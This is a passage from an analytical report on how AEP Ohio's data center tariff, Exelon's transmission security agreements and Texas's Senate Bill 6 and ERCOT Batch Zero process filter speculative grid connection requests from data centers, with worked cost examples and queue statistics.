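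A landowner who wants 300 MW and has a deed to suitable farmland, but no tenant, passes the site control test. The landowner can also truthfully report no duplicate requests, and may pay $100,000 for a study that could make the land more valuable. The request fails when the utility asks for a signed lease, or for $450 million in collateral, which is many times what the farm is worth.

But requiring a tenant at the start could turn away useful projects. According to the Edison Electric Institute, a $15 billion data center project for OpenAI's Stargate program is under way in Abilene, Texas, on a campus owned by Lancium, one of the companies that sell or lease land with a grid connection. A utility could instead study the landowner's request but order no equipment until someone posts collateral, with a deadline so that the request doesn't hold up others for years. The landowner would then have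 time to find a tenant or a financial backer, and other customers wouldn't pay for a substation in the meantime.

A hyperscaler that wants one data center but requests power at five sites is harder to catch. It can own all five sites, name itself as owner and tenant, and pass every credit check. Five study fees would total $500,000. Even the collateral may cost it little if the utility accepts a guarantee from the parent company.

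The contracts are a bigger obstacle. If the company signed at all five sites and later left four, it would owe $346 million in exit fees at the rate used above. That makes sense only if being able to choose the best site is worth more than the fees. For most companies it probably isn't, but the fees are only about a tenth of the cost of building a 300 MW data center, and a company racing to open one might pay them. More likely, it would keep all five requests open during the studies and sign at one site. Money at risk would then protect other customers from paying for four unneeded substations, but planners would still see 1,500 MW of requests until the company chose. A disclosure rule would help more at that stage, if the utilities or a grid operator could compare the answers.

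The opposite problem arises when a project has land, permits, a tenant and financing but opens two years late because its electrical equipment doesn't arrive. Better screening wouldn't have helped, because the project was real. A strict milestone could remove it from the queue and make it start over, and a large penalty could be out of proportion to the harm. AEP Ohio charges the full cost of construction if a customer cancels or is more than 12 months late, according to Latitude Media. In the earlier example, the customer would owe $200 million for the lines and substations, while two years of depreciation and return on them come to about $38 million.

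A minimum bill that follows the agreed load ramp is easier on the customer, but it may collect too little. In Pennsylvania, PPL charges a new customer for at least 80% of the demand in its ramp schedule until the cost of the upgrades has been covered. If the late project had agreed to reach 60 MW in its first year and 120 MW in its second, it would owe about $17 million for the two years at $10 per kilowatt a month, less than half of the $38 million. The utility's shareholders or other customers would have to cover the rest until the data center opened.

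The utility could close that gap by charging the late customer for the idle equipment while letting it keep its place. The utility would also need to change its forecast without dropping the project. Kahrl and Frick describe forecasts that apply a delay factor, the average number of months by which projects run late, separately from the probability that a project will open at all. Planners using this method can move the 300 MW back two years and still prepare for it.

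## How does AEP Ohio's tariff work, and what did it remove?

In July 2025, AEP Ohio, the AEP subsidiary that serves the Columbus area, began requiring new data centers to secure land, pay for a study, post collateral and sign a contract of up to 12 years. The utility has published the size of its queue before the tariff, after developers paid for studies, and after they signed contracts. These totals show how much demand dropped out at each stage, but not the reasons it did.

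### From a halt to a tariff

AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. Data center demand there grew from 100 MW in 2020 to about 600 MW in 2024, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. The utility had also signed agreements that would more than double the region's peak demand by 2030, from about 4,000 MW. Central Ohio imports its power over long-distance lines, and AEP's planners expected further growth to overload them.

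During the halt, developers could join a waiting list without signing anything. By May 2024, more than 50 customers had asked for over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites, according to the state commission's order, which Walmart (2025) filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. The requests totaled more than seven times the region's peak demand.

The same month, AEP Ohio asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) to approve new tariffs for data centers and cryptocurrency miners, with a minimum bill starting at 90% of contracted demand. The parties met seven times in September and then split. On 10 October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta's subsidiary Sidecat filed a settlement together with energy suppliers, cryptocurrency companies and manufacturers. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate, Walmart and two other groups filed another on 23 October. The settlements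 had many of the same types of terms but set them at different levels.

| Term | Technology companies' settlement | AEP Ohio's settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any new customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves the grid lacks capacity there | New data centers above 25 MW |
| Study fee | $10,000 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Lowest load ramp, years 1 to 4 | 30, 50, 70 and 90% | 50, 65, 80 and 90% |
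| Contract length after the ramp | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
| Earliest exit | Year 5 with a one-year fee, or year 7 or 9 with no fee | Five years after the ramp, with a three-year fee |
| Highest minimum bill | 85, 80 or 75%, falling as the contract gets longer | 85% |
| Capacity a customer may pass on | 50% | 25% |

The commission approved AEP Ohio's version 5–0 on 9 July 2025, according to its minutes (PUCO, 2025). The commission's one change allows a data center's financial sponsor to meet the collateral requirement if the sponsor co-signs the contract. The tariff took effect on 23 July, and the commission ordered AEP Ohio to end the halt.

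### What a developer has to commit

A developer can request a study only if it owns, leases or has an option on the site. It must also give the exact location, the final load and the load ramp. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* lists a fee of $10,000 for requests below 50 MW, $50,000 for requests from 50 MW to just under 100 MW, and $100,000 for requests of 100 MW or more.

After the study, AEP Ohio sends the developer two contracts and allows 60 days to sign them. One requires the developer to repay the full cost of construction if it cancels or runs more than 12 months late. The other is the long-term service agreement. According to the law firm Vorys' summary, *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center*, a developer that misses a deadline goes to the back of the line.

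The service agreement lasts eight years after a load ramp of up to four years, so the whole contract runs for eight to 12 years. A customer that uses all four ramp years must contract for at least 50% of its full capacity in the first year, 65% in the second, 80% in the third and 90% in the fourth.

The customer also posts collateral equal to half of all the minimum charges it will owe over the contract. In its tariff book, AEP Ohio (2026) exempts only customers that have ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and also hold more than ten times the required collateral in cash or its equivalent. A parent company that passes both tests can give a guarantee instead. Most hyperscalers could probably meet the tests themselves or through a parent. The required collateral falls by one year's minimum charges for each year the customer pays on time.

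Two other terms prevent customers from getting around the tariff. AEP Ohio counts the new sites of affiliated companies together. A customer can ask to transfer up to 25% of its capacity to another data center, but both companies must attest that neither paid the other more than the cost of the transfer, which rules out selling the capacity at a profit.

### The bill for a 100 MW data center

AEP Ohio bills a data center each month on its highest half-hour of demand or on a minimum, whichever is larger. During the ramp, the minimum is 85% of the capacity contracted for that year, not of the data center's full capacity. A 100 MW data center on the slowest permitted ramp would contract for 50 MW in its first year and pay for at least 42.5 MW each month.

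After the ramp, a sliding scale sets the minimum. For a contract above 75 MW, the formula is:

*minimum demand = 57.5 MW + (contract capacity − 75 MW), but no more than 85% of contract capacity*

For 100 MW, that comes to 82.5 MW. The 85% limit applies only above about 117 MW. The tariff also sets a second minimum, 85% of the customer's highest demand in the previous 11 months, so a data center that reached 100 MW would then pay for at least 85 MW for most of the following year.

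A data center of this size would normally connect at transmission voltage. AEP Ohio charges those customers $6.74 a month for each kilowatt of demand, plus fixed charges of $26,800 a month. At these 2026 rates, and leaving out minor charges and the electricity itself, the data center would owe at least:

| Year | Contracted demand (MW) | Minimum billed demand (MW) | Minimum charge for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
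| 1 | 50 | 42.5 | $3.8 million |
| 2 | 65 | 55.25 | $4.8 million |
| 3 | 80 | 68 | $5.8 million |
| 4 | 90 | 76.5 | $6.5 million |
| 5 to 12 | 100 | 82.5 | $7.0 million |

Over 12 years the minimum adds up to about $77 million, so the collateral would be about $38 million. If the data center never used more than 60 MW after the ramp, it would pay about $1.8 million a year for demand it didn't use. It could contract for about 21% more than it needs at no extra cost.

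The minimum charge mostly pays for wires. AEP Ohio owns no power plants, and its customers either buy electricity from a competing supplier or take a default supply that the utility arranges through auctions. If a large data center suddenly moved to the default supply, the price could rise for everyone else on it. In August 2026, PUCO ordered data centers to give 180 days' notice before returning to the default supply and to pay the full cost of the power AEP Ohio buys for them.

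#### When can a customer leave?

A customer can pay an exit fee to end its contract early, but only after completing five years beyond the ramp, which is the end of year nine if the ramp took four years. The fee is 36 months of minimum charges, about $21 million in this example.

At that point, the contract has exactly three years left. The customer owes the same minimum charges whether it pays the exit fee or stays to the end, so leaving early saves very little. A customer that shuts down in year three has no exit option and owes the minimum charges for the remaining years.

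A company that signs a contract but never opens its data center would do even worse, because AEP Ohio bills it on its full contract capacity for the whole initial term unless the two sides agree otherwise. At current rates, that is about $101 million over 12 years, plus the construction costs the company must repay. Even a very rich company would have little reason to sign contracts for five sites if it planned to use only one.

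### What the data center companies objected to

The technology companies argued that a 100 MW factory and a 100 MW data center receive the same service, so AEP Ohio couldn't treat them differently without measuring a difference in cost or risk. They pointed out that AEP Ohio's sister utilities in Indiana and West Virginia had agreed to terms covering all very large customers. The commission answered that Ohio law forbids only discrimination that lacks a reasonable basis. It found that data centers run near full power around the clock and can't easily move their use to hours of lower demand. It also found that data centers share an industry-wide risk, because a market slump or a large gain in efficiency could reduce demand at many of them at once.

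The shared risk is probably the better justification. Some factories also run day and night, but no other industry in central Ohio had made a comparable volume of requests. Data centers accounted for all but 400 MW of the 4,400 MW of growth that customers there had already signed for.

Sidecat objected that AEP Ohio had justified both the halt and the tariff with a one-page summary of three scenarios, but the commission considered the evidence sufficient. That judgment looks more reasonable after AEP's November 2025 study, which concluded that all 36 sites then under review, including four outside central Ohio, needed regional transmission upgrades. The finding also weakens the companies' proposal to apply stricter terms only where AEP Ohio could prove a shortage, since all 36 sites might have met that condition. But AEP carried out the study itself and assumed that the solution would be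 a line proposed by an AEP affiliate.

The two sides also disagreed about how large a minimum bill would protect other customers. An expert witness for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, calculated that 6,407 MW of new data centers with a 60% minimum would guarantee about $2.1 billion over eight years, in present value. A new high-voltage line would cost about $1.2 billion over 40 years, also in present value, so he considered 60% more than enough. AEP Ohio replied that the region might need three such lines. At $1.2 billion each, they would cost $3.6 billion, while an 85% minimum would guarantee roughly $3 billion. By these rough numbers, even an 85% minimum would fully protect other customers only if data centers used more than the minimum or stayed longer than eight years.

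Amazon's witness argued for a lower minimum because a data center's actual peak usually falls below the capacity it requests. Designers plan for the worst conditions, such as the cooling needed on the hottest days. The witness added that a data center's equipment may change several times during a 12-year contract. The commission's staff worried that a 75% minimum, which the rival settlement offered with its longest contract, would let a customer request a third more capacity than it needed without paying for the excess.

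The commission stressed that a data center that forecasts accurately pays the same rates as other large customers. This is a good answer to the complaint about prices, but the data center still bears the cost of posting collateral and the risk of a 12-year commitment.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association called the tariff discriminatory and poorly supported in *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025), and said it was considering an appeal. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, also objected, arguing in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that AEP Ohio risked driving data centers to other states. But the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, maintained in *Quick Facts* that the technology companies' alternative would have shifted more of the cost onto household bills.

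### From 30 GW to 5.6 GW

When the tariff took effect, developers had 45 days to request and pay for a study. By the 8 September 2025 deadline, they had done so for 36 sites totaling 13,022.7 MW, according to AEP Ohio's letter to its customers (2025). Utility Dive described this as a fall from 30 GW to 13 GW and linked it to the 85% minimum bill.

Central Ohio's requests fell more steeply, by about two-thirds, to 9,807.7 MW at 32 sites. The earlier 30,000 MW covered only that region, while the later total included 3,215 MW elsewhere in AEP Ohio's territory. The average request per site in central Ohio shrank only slightly, from roughly 330 MW to 306 MW, so the decline came mainly from sites leaving the queue.

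At this stage, a developer needed only rights to the land, details of the project and a fee of at most $100,000. It did not yet have to accept the minimum bill. Some developers probably read the contract terms, decided they would never sign and dropped out without paying the fee. Others may have had no land. More than two years had also passed since the halt began, long enough for a company with a real project to find power elsewhere.

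Duplicates within AEP Ohio's own list could also explain part of the fall. About 50 customers had named 90 sites. If each customer needed only one site, the other 40 would account for roughly 13,000 MW at the average size. The number of duplicates is probably lower, because a hyperscaler may want several data centers in the same region.

In November, AEP Ohio told the remaining developers that it couldn't serve any of them until a new 765-kilovolt line from Indiana opened, probably in late 2031. Developers of 4,353.2 MW in central Ohio would have to wait for another regional upgrade, for which the utility used a planning date of 2033. They then had 60 days to sign.

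By 12 February 2026, developers had signed for 5,642 MW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further*. In central Ohio, the signed total was 4,842 MW, less than a sixth of what developers had requested there in 2024. The article's expected opening dates, by 2030, conflict with AEP Ohio's letter and look too early.

The second drop removed 7,381 MW, or 57% of the demand AEP Ohio had just studied. The developers who left had shown some control over their land and paid for a study, so this group probably included more real projects than the one that left in September. They also had good reasons to leave, because the contract was expensive and the power was at least six years away. A developer whose tenant needed to open in 2028 might have refused to sign even if the contract had no minimum bill.

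The results by location don't show which of these reasons mattered most. Developers signed for 49% of the studied power in central Ohio and 25% elsewhere, where no site had the later 2033 date. The lower share elsewhere might suggest that the wait mattered less than the cost, but there were only four sites outside central Ohio, so one or two large withdrawals could account for the whole difference.

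Enverus, an energy research company, tried to estimate the effect of cost alone. It found that a tariff like AEP Ohio's could add $10 million to a 100 MW data center's first-year costs and cut new requests by half, Utility Dive reported. The cost estimate is much higher than the $3.8 million first-year minimum at AEP Ohio's current transmission-voltage rates, so it probably includes other expenses or assumes higher rates. The predicted cut is close to the actual fall in Ohio, but Enverus' analyst cited that fall as an example of the effect, so the two may not be independent evidence. Neither measures how many of the lost requests were speculative.

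Most of the requests that disappeared by September probably were duplicates, had no land or had little chance of being built, since a serious developer could have stayed in line for $100,000. The later 7,381 MW is harder to judge. Even if all of it came from real projects that found the price too high or the wait too long, they would make up only about a quarter of the original 30,000 MW, not counting any real projects that had already left during the halt.

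A signed contract doesn't guarantee that a data center will open, either. AEP Ohio had signed agreements for another 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, bringing the total to 17,861 MW, nearly twice the highest demand on its system in 2023. Those earlier customers owe a minimum of only 60% and kept their old collateral terms. They risked less when they signed, so their 12,219 MW is more doubtful than the 5,642 MW signed under the tariff. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association warned that more than two-thirds of requests may never materialize, but it relied on a national count, which doesn't show how much of AEP Ohio's signed total is inflated. AEP Ohio's settlement gave existing customers above 25 MW one chance to reduce their contracted capacity, as long as this left no equipment stranded.

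## How do Exelon's security agreements work, and what did they remove?

Exelon, which owns ComEd in northern Illinois and five other utilities, signs a separate contract, called a transmission security agreement, with each large customer and files it with FERC. AEP Ohio, by contrast, applies one set of published terms to every new data center. PECO, Exelon's utility in southeast Pennsylvania, signed the first agreement with Amazon, according to Utility Dive's *Exelon seeks power supply role*. ComEd signed its first eight in December 2025. By July 2026, it had moved to cancel four of them, and Exelon had cut its figure for likely data center demand by nearly 40%.

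### What a customer promises

ComEd asks any project above 50 MW to commit to ten years of payments for transmission service, whether or not it uses the service. The payments follow the load ramp the customer requested. The customer also posts a bank letter of credit as collateral.

In February 2026, FERC accepted one of these contracts, for a campus that Aligned Data Centers is building in Coal City, Illinois. FERC's *Order Accepting Transmission Security Agreement* (2026) describes the main clauses. The load ramp lists dates and the megawatts that Aligned will add on each. Aligned has a limited time to ask for changes before ComEd starts work, and it can mainly just make some dates later, because it can't move the first date forward or alter the megawatts in any step.

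Aligned must also have its own facilities ready on time. The agreement protects ComEd if Aligned builds late, never opens, closes early or falls behind the ramp.

The letter of credit must last as long as the agreement. If the bank declines to renew it and Aligned finds no replacement, ComEd can draw the full amount and hold it as cash. But Aligned doesn't have to replenish the letter of credit after ComEd draws on it, so each missed payment leaves less security to cover later ones.

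Each year after the data center opens, ComEd checks whether Aligned or its electricity supplier has paid a minimum amount for transmission. If not, Aligned pays the difference, up to a cap. If Aligned ends the agreement early, it owes a fee that depends on the year. If it gives up only part of its capacity, it owes the same share of the fee. ComEd promises to credit all this money against the transmission costs that other customers pay.

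### A customer that asks for 200 MW and uses 120 MW

The minimum is lower than ComEd's public description suggests. The Aligned agreement calculates it as:

*minimum payment = 80% × the transmission charges on 80% of the scheduled load*

Together, the two percentages make 64%, so a customer that schedules 200 MW guarantees payment for only 128 MW.

Suppose transmission service costs $50,000 a year per megawatt, and ComEd builds lines and substations that cost $10 million a year to serve a 200 MW data center. If the data center used all 200 MW, its charges would cover that cost. The table shows who would pay if it used only 120 MW or never opened.

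| Case | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 120 MW, no agreement | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Uses 120 MW, with agreement | $6.4 million | $3.6 million |
| Never opens, no agreement | $0 | $10.0 million |
| Never opens, with agreement | $6.4 million | $3.6 million |

The agreement makes a large difference if the data center never opens, although the developer could end the contract and pay the termination fee instead. It has much less effect on a real data center that requests more power than it needs. A customer that needs 128 MW can schedule 200 MW and never make a shortfall payment, while AEP Ohio, which has an 85% minimum, would bill the same customer for 170 MW.

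In a fact sheet for local communities, ComEd describes a stronger promise, in which the letter of credit covers revenue for the customer's whole requested load. Under those terms, the data center would pay the full $10 million and other customers would pay nothing. ComEd negotiates each agreement separately, so some may set a higher minimum than Aligned's.

Other customers don't always pay more when a data center falls short. If the new equipment cost only $5 million a year, the data center's $6 million in ordinary charges would more than cover it, and everyone else's rates would fall slightly. How much the agreement protects other customers therefore depends on the cost of the upgrades, and the Aligned agreement doesn't identify any upgrades.

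### Why FERC accepted the contract without checking its terms

FERC normally must ensure that the rates it regulates are "just and reasonable." But when two experienced companies bargain freely over a contract that applies only to them, FERC presumes that the contract meets that standard. Lawyers call this the Mobile-Sierra presumption, after two Supreme Court cases from 1956. An opponent can overcome it only by showing that the contract seriously harms the public interest. FERC applied the presumption to the Aligned agreement, so it never decided whether 64% was enough.

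All five commissioners voted to accept the contract, but three wrote separately. Chairman Laura Swett and Commissioner David LaCerte stressed that FERC can still step in if evidence shows serious harm, especially to people outside the contract, such as ratepayers. Commissioner Judy Chang thought the agreement was better than nothing but doubted that contracts like it would protect other customers, because neither company had negotiated on their behalf.

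Chang gave the example of a 600 MW data center that guarantees payment for 75% of its load, or 450 MW. If it uses no more than that and ComEd has to spend more than about $200 million on upgrades for it, other customers' rates go up. At Aligned's 64%, the guarantee would cover 384 MW, and the spending threshold would fall proportionally to about $170 million. Chang added that customers pay for a transmission line over its whole life, perhaps 40 years, while the agreements last about ten.

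ComEd had answered that 6,700 MW of new demand would need only $950 million of upgrades and would lower other customers' rates. By Chang's ratio, even the 64% minimum would support about $1.9 billion of upgrades for that much demand, about twice ComEd's estimate. But she warned that the estimate was preliminary and might leave out some costs.

In October 2026, *It's projected to cost ComEd $3.1B to connect data centers* (Dougherty, 2026) reported a projection more than three times as high. The two estimates may cover different groups of data centers, so they don't show that the cost of the same work tripled. Still, guaranteeing enough to support $3.1 billion of upgrades would take nearly 11,000 MW of agreements on Aligned's terms, and all of Exelon's utilities together had about 4,000 MW in July. The data centers could cover the rest by using more than their minimums, but the agreements don't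 require them to.

Chang suggested charging each new customer the higher of the standard transmission rate and the cost of its own upgrades. Swett and LaCerte replied that FERC's policy lets a utility use either method and doesn't require the higher one. As long as Aligned keeps to its ramp, its agreement commits ComEd to argue for adding the upgrade costs to the rates that all ComEd transmission customers pay.

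Developers may also not be able to bargain freely. ComEd's fact sheet calls the commitment "a condition of service," and a developer that has already chosen a site in northern Illinois can't hire another utility to deliver the power. ComEd asked Illinois regulators to make a signed agreement a formal requirement for retail service, a request the power company NRG Energy opposed. Chang noted that if the regulators agreed, FERC might have to reconsider the presumption, since the contracts would no longer be purely voluntary. In March, the regulators approved larger deposits for big data center projects, according to Bisnow's *Joliet OKs $20B Data Center As Illinois Eyes Higher Developer Costs*.

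The agreements also cover only transmission. PJM's market monitor, an independent watchdog for the region's power market, objected that neither PECO nor PJM had tested whether there would be enough power plants to serve Amazon's data center, according to S&P Global (2025). A customer that fully honors its agreement can still add to a power shortage that raises electricity prices for everyone.

### The $1 letter of credit

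The four agreements that ComEd moved to cancel were with Karis Critical, Edged, Monarch Energy and PowerHouse Hillwood, according to New Project Media's *ComEd cancels half of first TSA cluster, PowerHouse plans to protest*. ComEd told FERC that the last three customers' applications for retail service had lapsed because they were withdrawn. PowerHouse Hillwood disputed this.

PowerHouse Hillwood, a venture of PowerHouse Data Centers and the developer Hillwood, plans a $20 billion, 1.8 GW campus in Joliet, southwest of Chicago. By most tests of readiness, the project looked serious. The developer had a contract to buy the 795-acre site, according to the City of Joliet's *Annexation and Development Agreement* (2026). The city council voted 8–1 in March 2026 to annex the land, subject to conditions, according to Data Center Frontier's *Hillwood, PowerHouse Advance $20B Joliet Data Campus as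 Midwest AI Buildout Accelerates*. FERC had also approved the security agreement.

On 24 July, ComEd notified FERC that it had canceled the agreement and accused PowerHouse of failing to provide the required credit support. Three days later, PowerHouse told FERC that it had received no advance notice, had spent millions of dollars on the project and wanted to go ahead. In August, it asked FERC to reject the cancellation.

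*FERC rejects ComEd's cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC rejected the cancellation in September. The letter of credit behind the $20 billion project was for $1, which drew skepticism from FERC Commissioner David LaCerte. Exelon's $1 billion of collateral for about 4 GW averages $250,000 per megawatt. At that rate, a 1.8 GW project would post about $450 million.

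The case shows why a signed agreement is weak evidence until the customer has posted the collateral. With $1 in security, ComEd would have to recover any missed payments from PowerHouse directly, and other customers would have little protection if PowerHouse couldn't pay. But a developer with a site, a favorable council vote and a wish to continue doesn't look like typical phantom demand. The project may be real but still lack a tenant or lender willing to back it.

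### What Exelon's revision shows

In September 2025, Exelon (2025) told PJM that high-probability requests at its utilities had risen from 8 GW to 20 GW in a year. It then reported 18 GW to investors until 30 July 2026, when it lowered the total to 11 GW, with about 9 GW at ComEd and 2 GW at the Mid-Atlantic utilities.

| | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "High probability" demand | 18 GW | 11 GW |
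| Demand with signed agreements | About 8 GW | About 4 GW |
| Collateral posted | About $1 billion | About $1 billion |
| Wider pipeline, as reported | 43 GW | 25 GW |

Jeanne Jones, Exelon's chief financial officer, told analysts on a call that the company had "weeded out speculative projects" by studying requests in groups, offering agreements and then requiring collateral (Exelon (2026) published the figures on that call). The collateral supports her account. T&D World reported that signed demand had fallen from about 8 GW to 4 GW since May. Exelon's chief executive put the collateral at about $1 billion in May, according to MarketBeat's *Exelon Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and the total has not visibly fallen since. Both collateral figures are rounded, but the customers who left had probably posted very little.

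Exelon also had a reason not to exaggerate the cut, because investors value a utility partly on its expected growth. Exelon's shares fell 3% that day.

But Exelon had changed what it counted. In late 2025, the 18 GW total covered projects that were in official phases of engineering and had paid deposits. The July total included projects in advanced design or with FERC-approved agreements, according to BTW Media. A project with a paid deposit and early engineering work could drop out of the total without any change by its developer. Exelon doesn't publish a list of the projects that entered or left, so outsiders can't tell whether a project withdrew or no longer met the definition.

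The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Exelon's 40% Forecast Drop Offers a Warning for Ohio* (2026) nevertheless treated all 7 GW as demand that disappeared once developers had to show their projects were real. PowerHouse alone is a reason for caution about that claim, because if Exelon had counted its full 1.8 GW, one disputed cancellation that FERC later rejected would account for about a quarter of the drop.

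The fall in the wider pipeline is even less certain. Utility Dive reported a decline from about 43 GW to 25 GW. But on the July call, Wells Fargo analyst Shar Pourreza added the new 11 GW and 25 GW figures, compared the 36 GW total with the earlier 43 GW, and asked whether Exelon had simply reclassified its queue. Jones agreed that the company had updated its numbers but didn't say how much of the change came from reclassification.

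Pourreza's comparison fits the numbers well. If the 43 GW in May included the 18 GW of high-probability projects, the rest of the pipeline was 25 GW, the same figure Exelon reported in July. The total would then have fallen by 7 GW, or 16%, entirely in the high-probability group. If the 43 GW excluded those projects, the total fell from 61 GW to 36 GW, or 41%. The first reading seems more likely, though new requests could have replaced others that left.

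The remaining high-probability total is also less secure than it sounds, because only 4 GW of the 11 GW has signed agreements and collateral. Jones said the other 7 GW came from projects that began before Exelon introduced the agreements, so they haven't gone through the process she credits with removing speculative projects. She said the company felt "very comfortable" they would continue. She may be right, since they are further along in design and Exelon's past forecasts for Chicago were not inflated. By September 2025, actual demand from large customers at ComEd was running 13% above what the utility had submitted to PJM.

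Exelon left its $41.7 billion spending plan for 2026 to 2029 unchanged because, Jones said, the plan had never included speculative projects. In May, though, Exelon had added $1.5 billion for transmission, partly to connect data centers with signed agreements. Half of that signed demand was gone by July. Exelon may have planned only for customers that had posted collateral, in which case the cancellations wouldn't affect its spending.

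The third-quarter results, at the end of October, still showed roughly 11 GW of high-probability demand, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026). The total had held steady for one quarter, which is too short to show whether the new criteria predict which data centers will open.

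## Why did Texas halt new connections?

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit every data center trying to connect to the main Texas grid, and to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. ERCOT was considering 474 GW of requests from large customers, about 90% of them for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Abbott warned that growth on this scale could endanger the grid. AEP Ohio and ComEd had used contracts to find out which customers were serious. Texas had passed a law for the same purpose a year earlier, and ERCOT was still sorting its queue when Abbott ordered the halt.

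### How the queue grew

In 2023, ERCOT's queue held about 48 GW, a little more than half of the grid's record demand. By August 2026, it held more than five times the record, even though the record had risen. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that demand peaked at 91 GW on 22 July 2026, up from the old record of 85.5 GW.

| Date | Requests in ERCOT's queue | Multiple of the record peak at the time |
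|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48 GW | 0.6 |
| Late 2025 | 226 GW | 2.6 |
| April 2026 | 410 GW | 4.8 |
| June 2026 | 438 GW | 5.1 |
| August 2026 | 474 GW | 5.2 |

ERCOT didn't expect to serve all of this. In June, it said that premature connection requests from data centers had made its demand forecasts wrong, as Cobler reported in *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

### What Senate Bill 6 requires

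Senate Bill 6 became law in June 2025 and applies to customers that want 75 MW or more. These customers must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the study, make a financial commitment and disclose any substantially similar request they have filed. They must also tell ERCOT about their backup generators and may have to cut their use of grid power in an emergency, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Emergency cuts protect other customers if more data centers open than the state's power plants can serve, but they don't help identify speculative requests.

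The Public Utility Commission of Texas had to turn the law into detailed rules, and it published a strict draft in March 2026. If a developer withdrew or failed to meet its milestones, the utility would deduct its costs from the developer's security and return only 20% of the rest, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A developer could recover all of its remaining security only after running at its contracted peak for five years.

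These terms would have deterred many hedges. At $50,000 per megawatt, the amount most projects later had to post for ERCOT's first group study, a 300 MW data center would put up $15 million. If the developer withdrew before the utility had spent anything, it would get back $3 million and lose $12 million. For the company with a one-in-five chance of using the site, the expected loss would be $9.6 million, more than twice the $4 million the place was worth to it. With a full refund, it would lose only the interest, $1.2 million a year at 8%, so it could hold the place for about three years before losing more than the place was worth.

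The draft was unpopular with utilities as well as developers. The forfeited money would have reduced the investment on which utilities earn a return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) pointed out that other customers would have benefited, but utilities could have lost significant earnings.

The commission adopted its final rule on 18 September 2026, 15 months after the bill became law. Before then, it dropped a non-refundable interconnection fee and gave developers more time to meet the milestones for switching on, as DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

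Generous refunds make it cheaper to hold a place in line, but they can also encourage developers to leave. A developer that would lose $12 million by withdrawing may stay and hope for a tenant. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that the commission might return more money to developers who left, because the state wanted a shorter queue. The best terms would probably charge developers little for leaving early and much more for leaving after the utility has started to plan around them.

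Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis credit the law's terms with slowing speculative filings, but the queue totals only partly support this. The queue grew by 184 GW between late 2025 and April 2026, or more than 30 GW a month. Growth then slowed to roughly 14 GW a month until mid-June, but rose again to more than 20 GW a month before the halt. These are net changes, so there could have been many withdrawals and even more new requests.

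The law also hadn't been fully tested, because the commission was still writing the rule to implement it throughout this period. Developers may have hurried to file before the rule took effect. Senate Bill 6 may have discouraged some requests, but not enough to shrink the queue.

### Batch Zero

Until 2026, ERCOT and the utilities studied large projects one at a time. An engineer studying a 300 MW data center had to assume which nearby projects would also open, and the result went out of date when one of them withdrew or changed size. With more than 1,800 projects in line, the studies could hardly stay current. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, told the Texas Tribune that the process was not designed for so many requests.

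Batch Zero is ERCOT's one-time study of hundreds of these projects together. ERCOT's board adopted the plan on 2 June and the commission approved it on 18 June. According to ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026), ERCOT first decides which projects qualify, then studies the whole system and allocates power to each project. Developers have to commit money to keep their allocation. ERCOT then repeats the study with only the projects whose developers committed money, and produces a single plan for new transmission lines.

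The allocation specifies how many megawatts each developer can have in each year from 2028 to 2032, the upgrade costs, and the financial commitment the developer must make, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state lawmakers by ERCOT's chief executive. For example, a 300 MW project might get 100 MW in 2028 and the rest in 2031. Its developer could then decide whether the site was still worth the money. A company hedging between several Texas sites could compare their allocations and drop the worst sites before ERCOT planned any lines for them.

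ERCOT sorts the requests into three classes. A "base load" project keeps the capacity that earlier studies gave it. (In the power industry, the term normally means demand that continues around the clock.) A "studied load" has to share the remaining capacity. An excluded project must wait for a later batch.

Developers badly wanted to be in the first batch. Projects in that batch could get most of the power available on the grid until 2032, while later projects might wait years for new lines, according to Webb (2026) in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

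To qualify, a project needed a completed study and had to submit a dynamic model by 10 July. The model is the technical data that ERCOT uses to simulate how the data center will behave on the grid. Most projects also had to post the $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Dominion asks for 30 times as much before any discount for good credit, and Exelon's customers had posted about five times as much on average.

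Vegas gave lawmakers a preliminary sorting of the queue as of 28 July, six days before Abbott's order:

| Status | Projects | Requested power | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 433 MW |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 898 MW |
| Left out, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW | 426 MW |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

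The rows add up to 498 GW, more than the 474 GW in the governor's letter, but to only 688 projects. ERCOT may have counted on different dates or used different definitions, so the shares are more useful than the exact totals. About 59% of the requested power failed to qualify.

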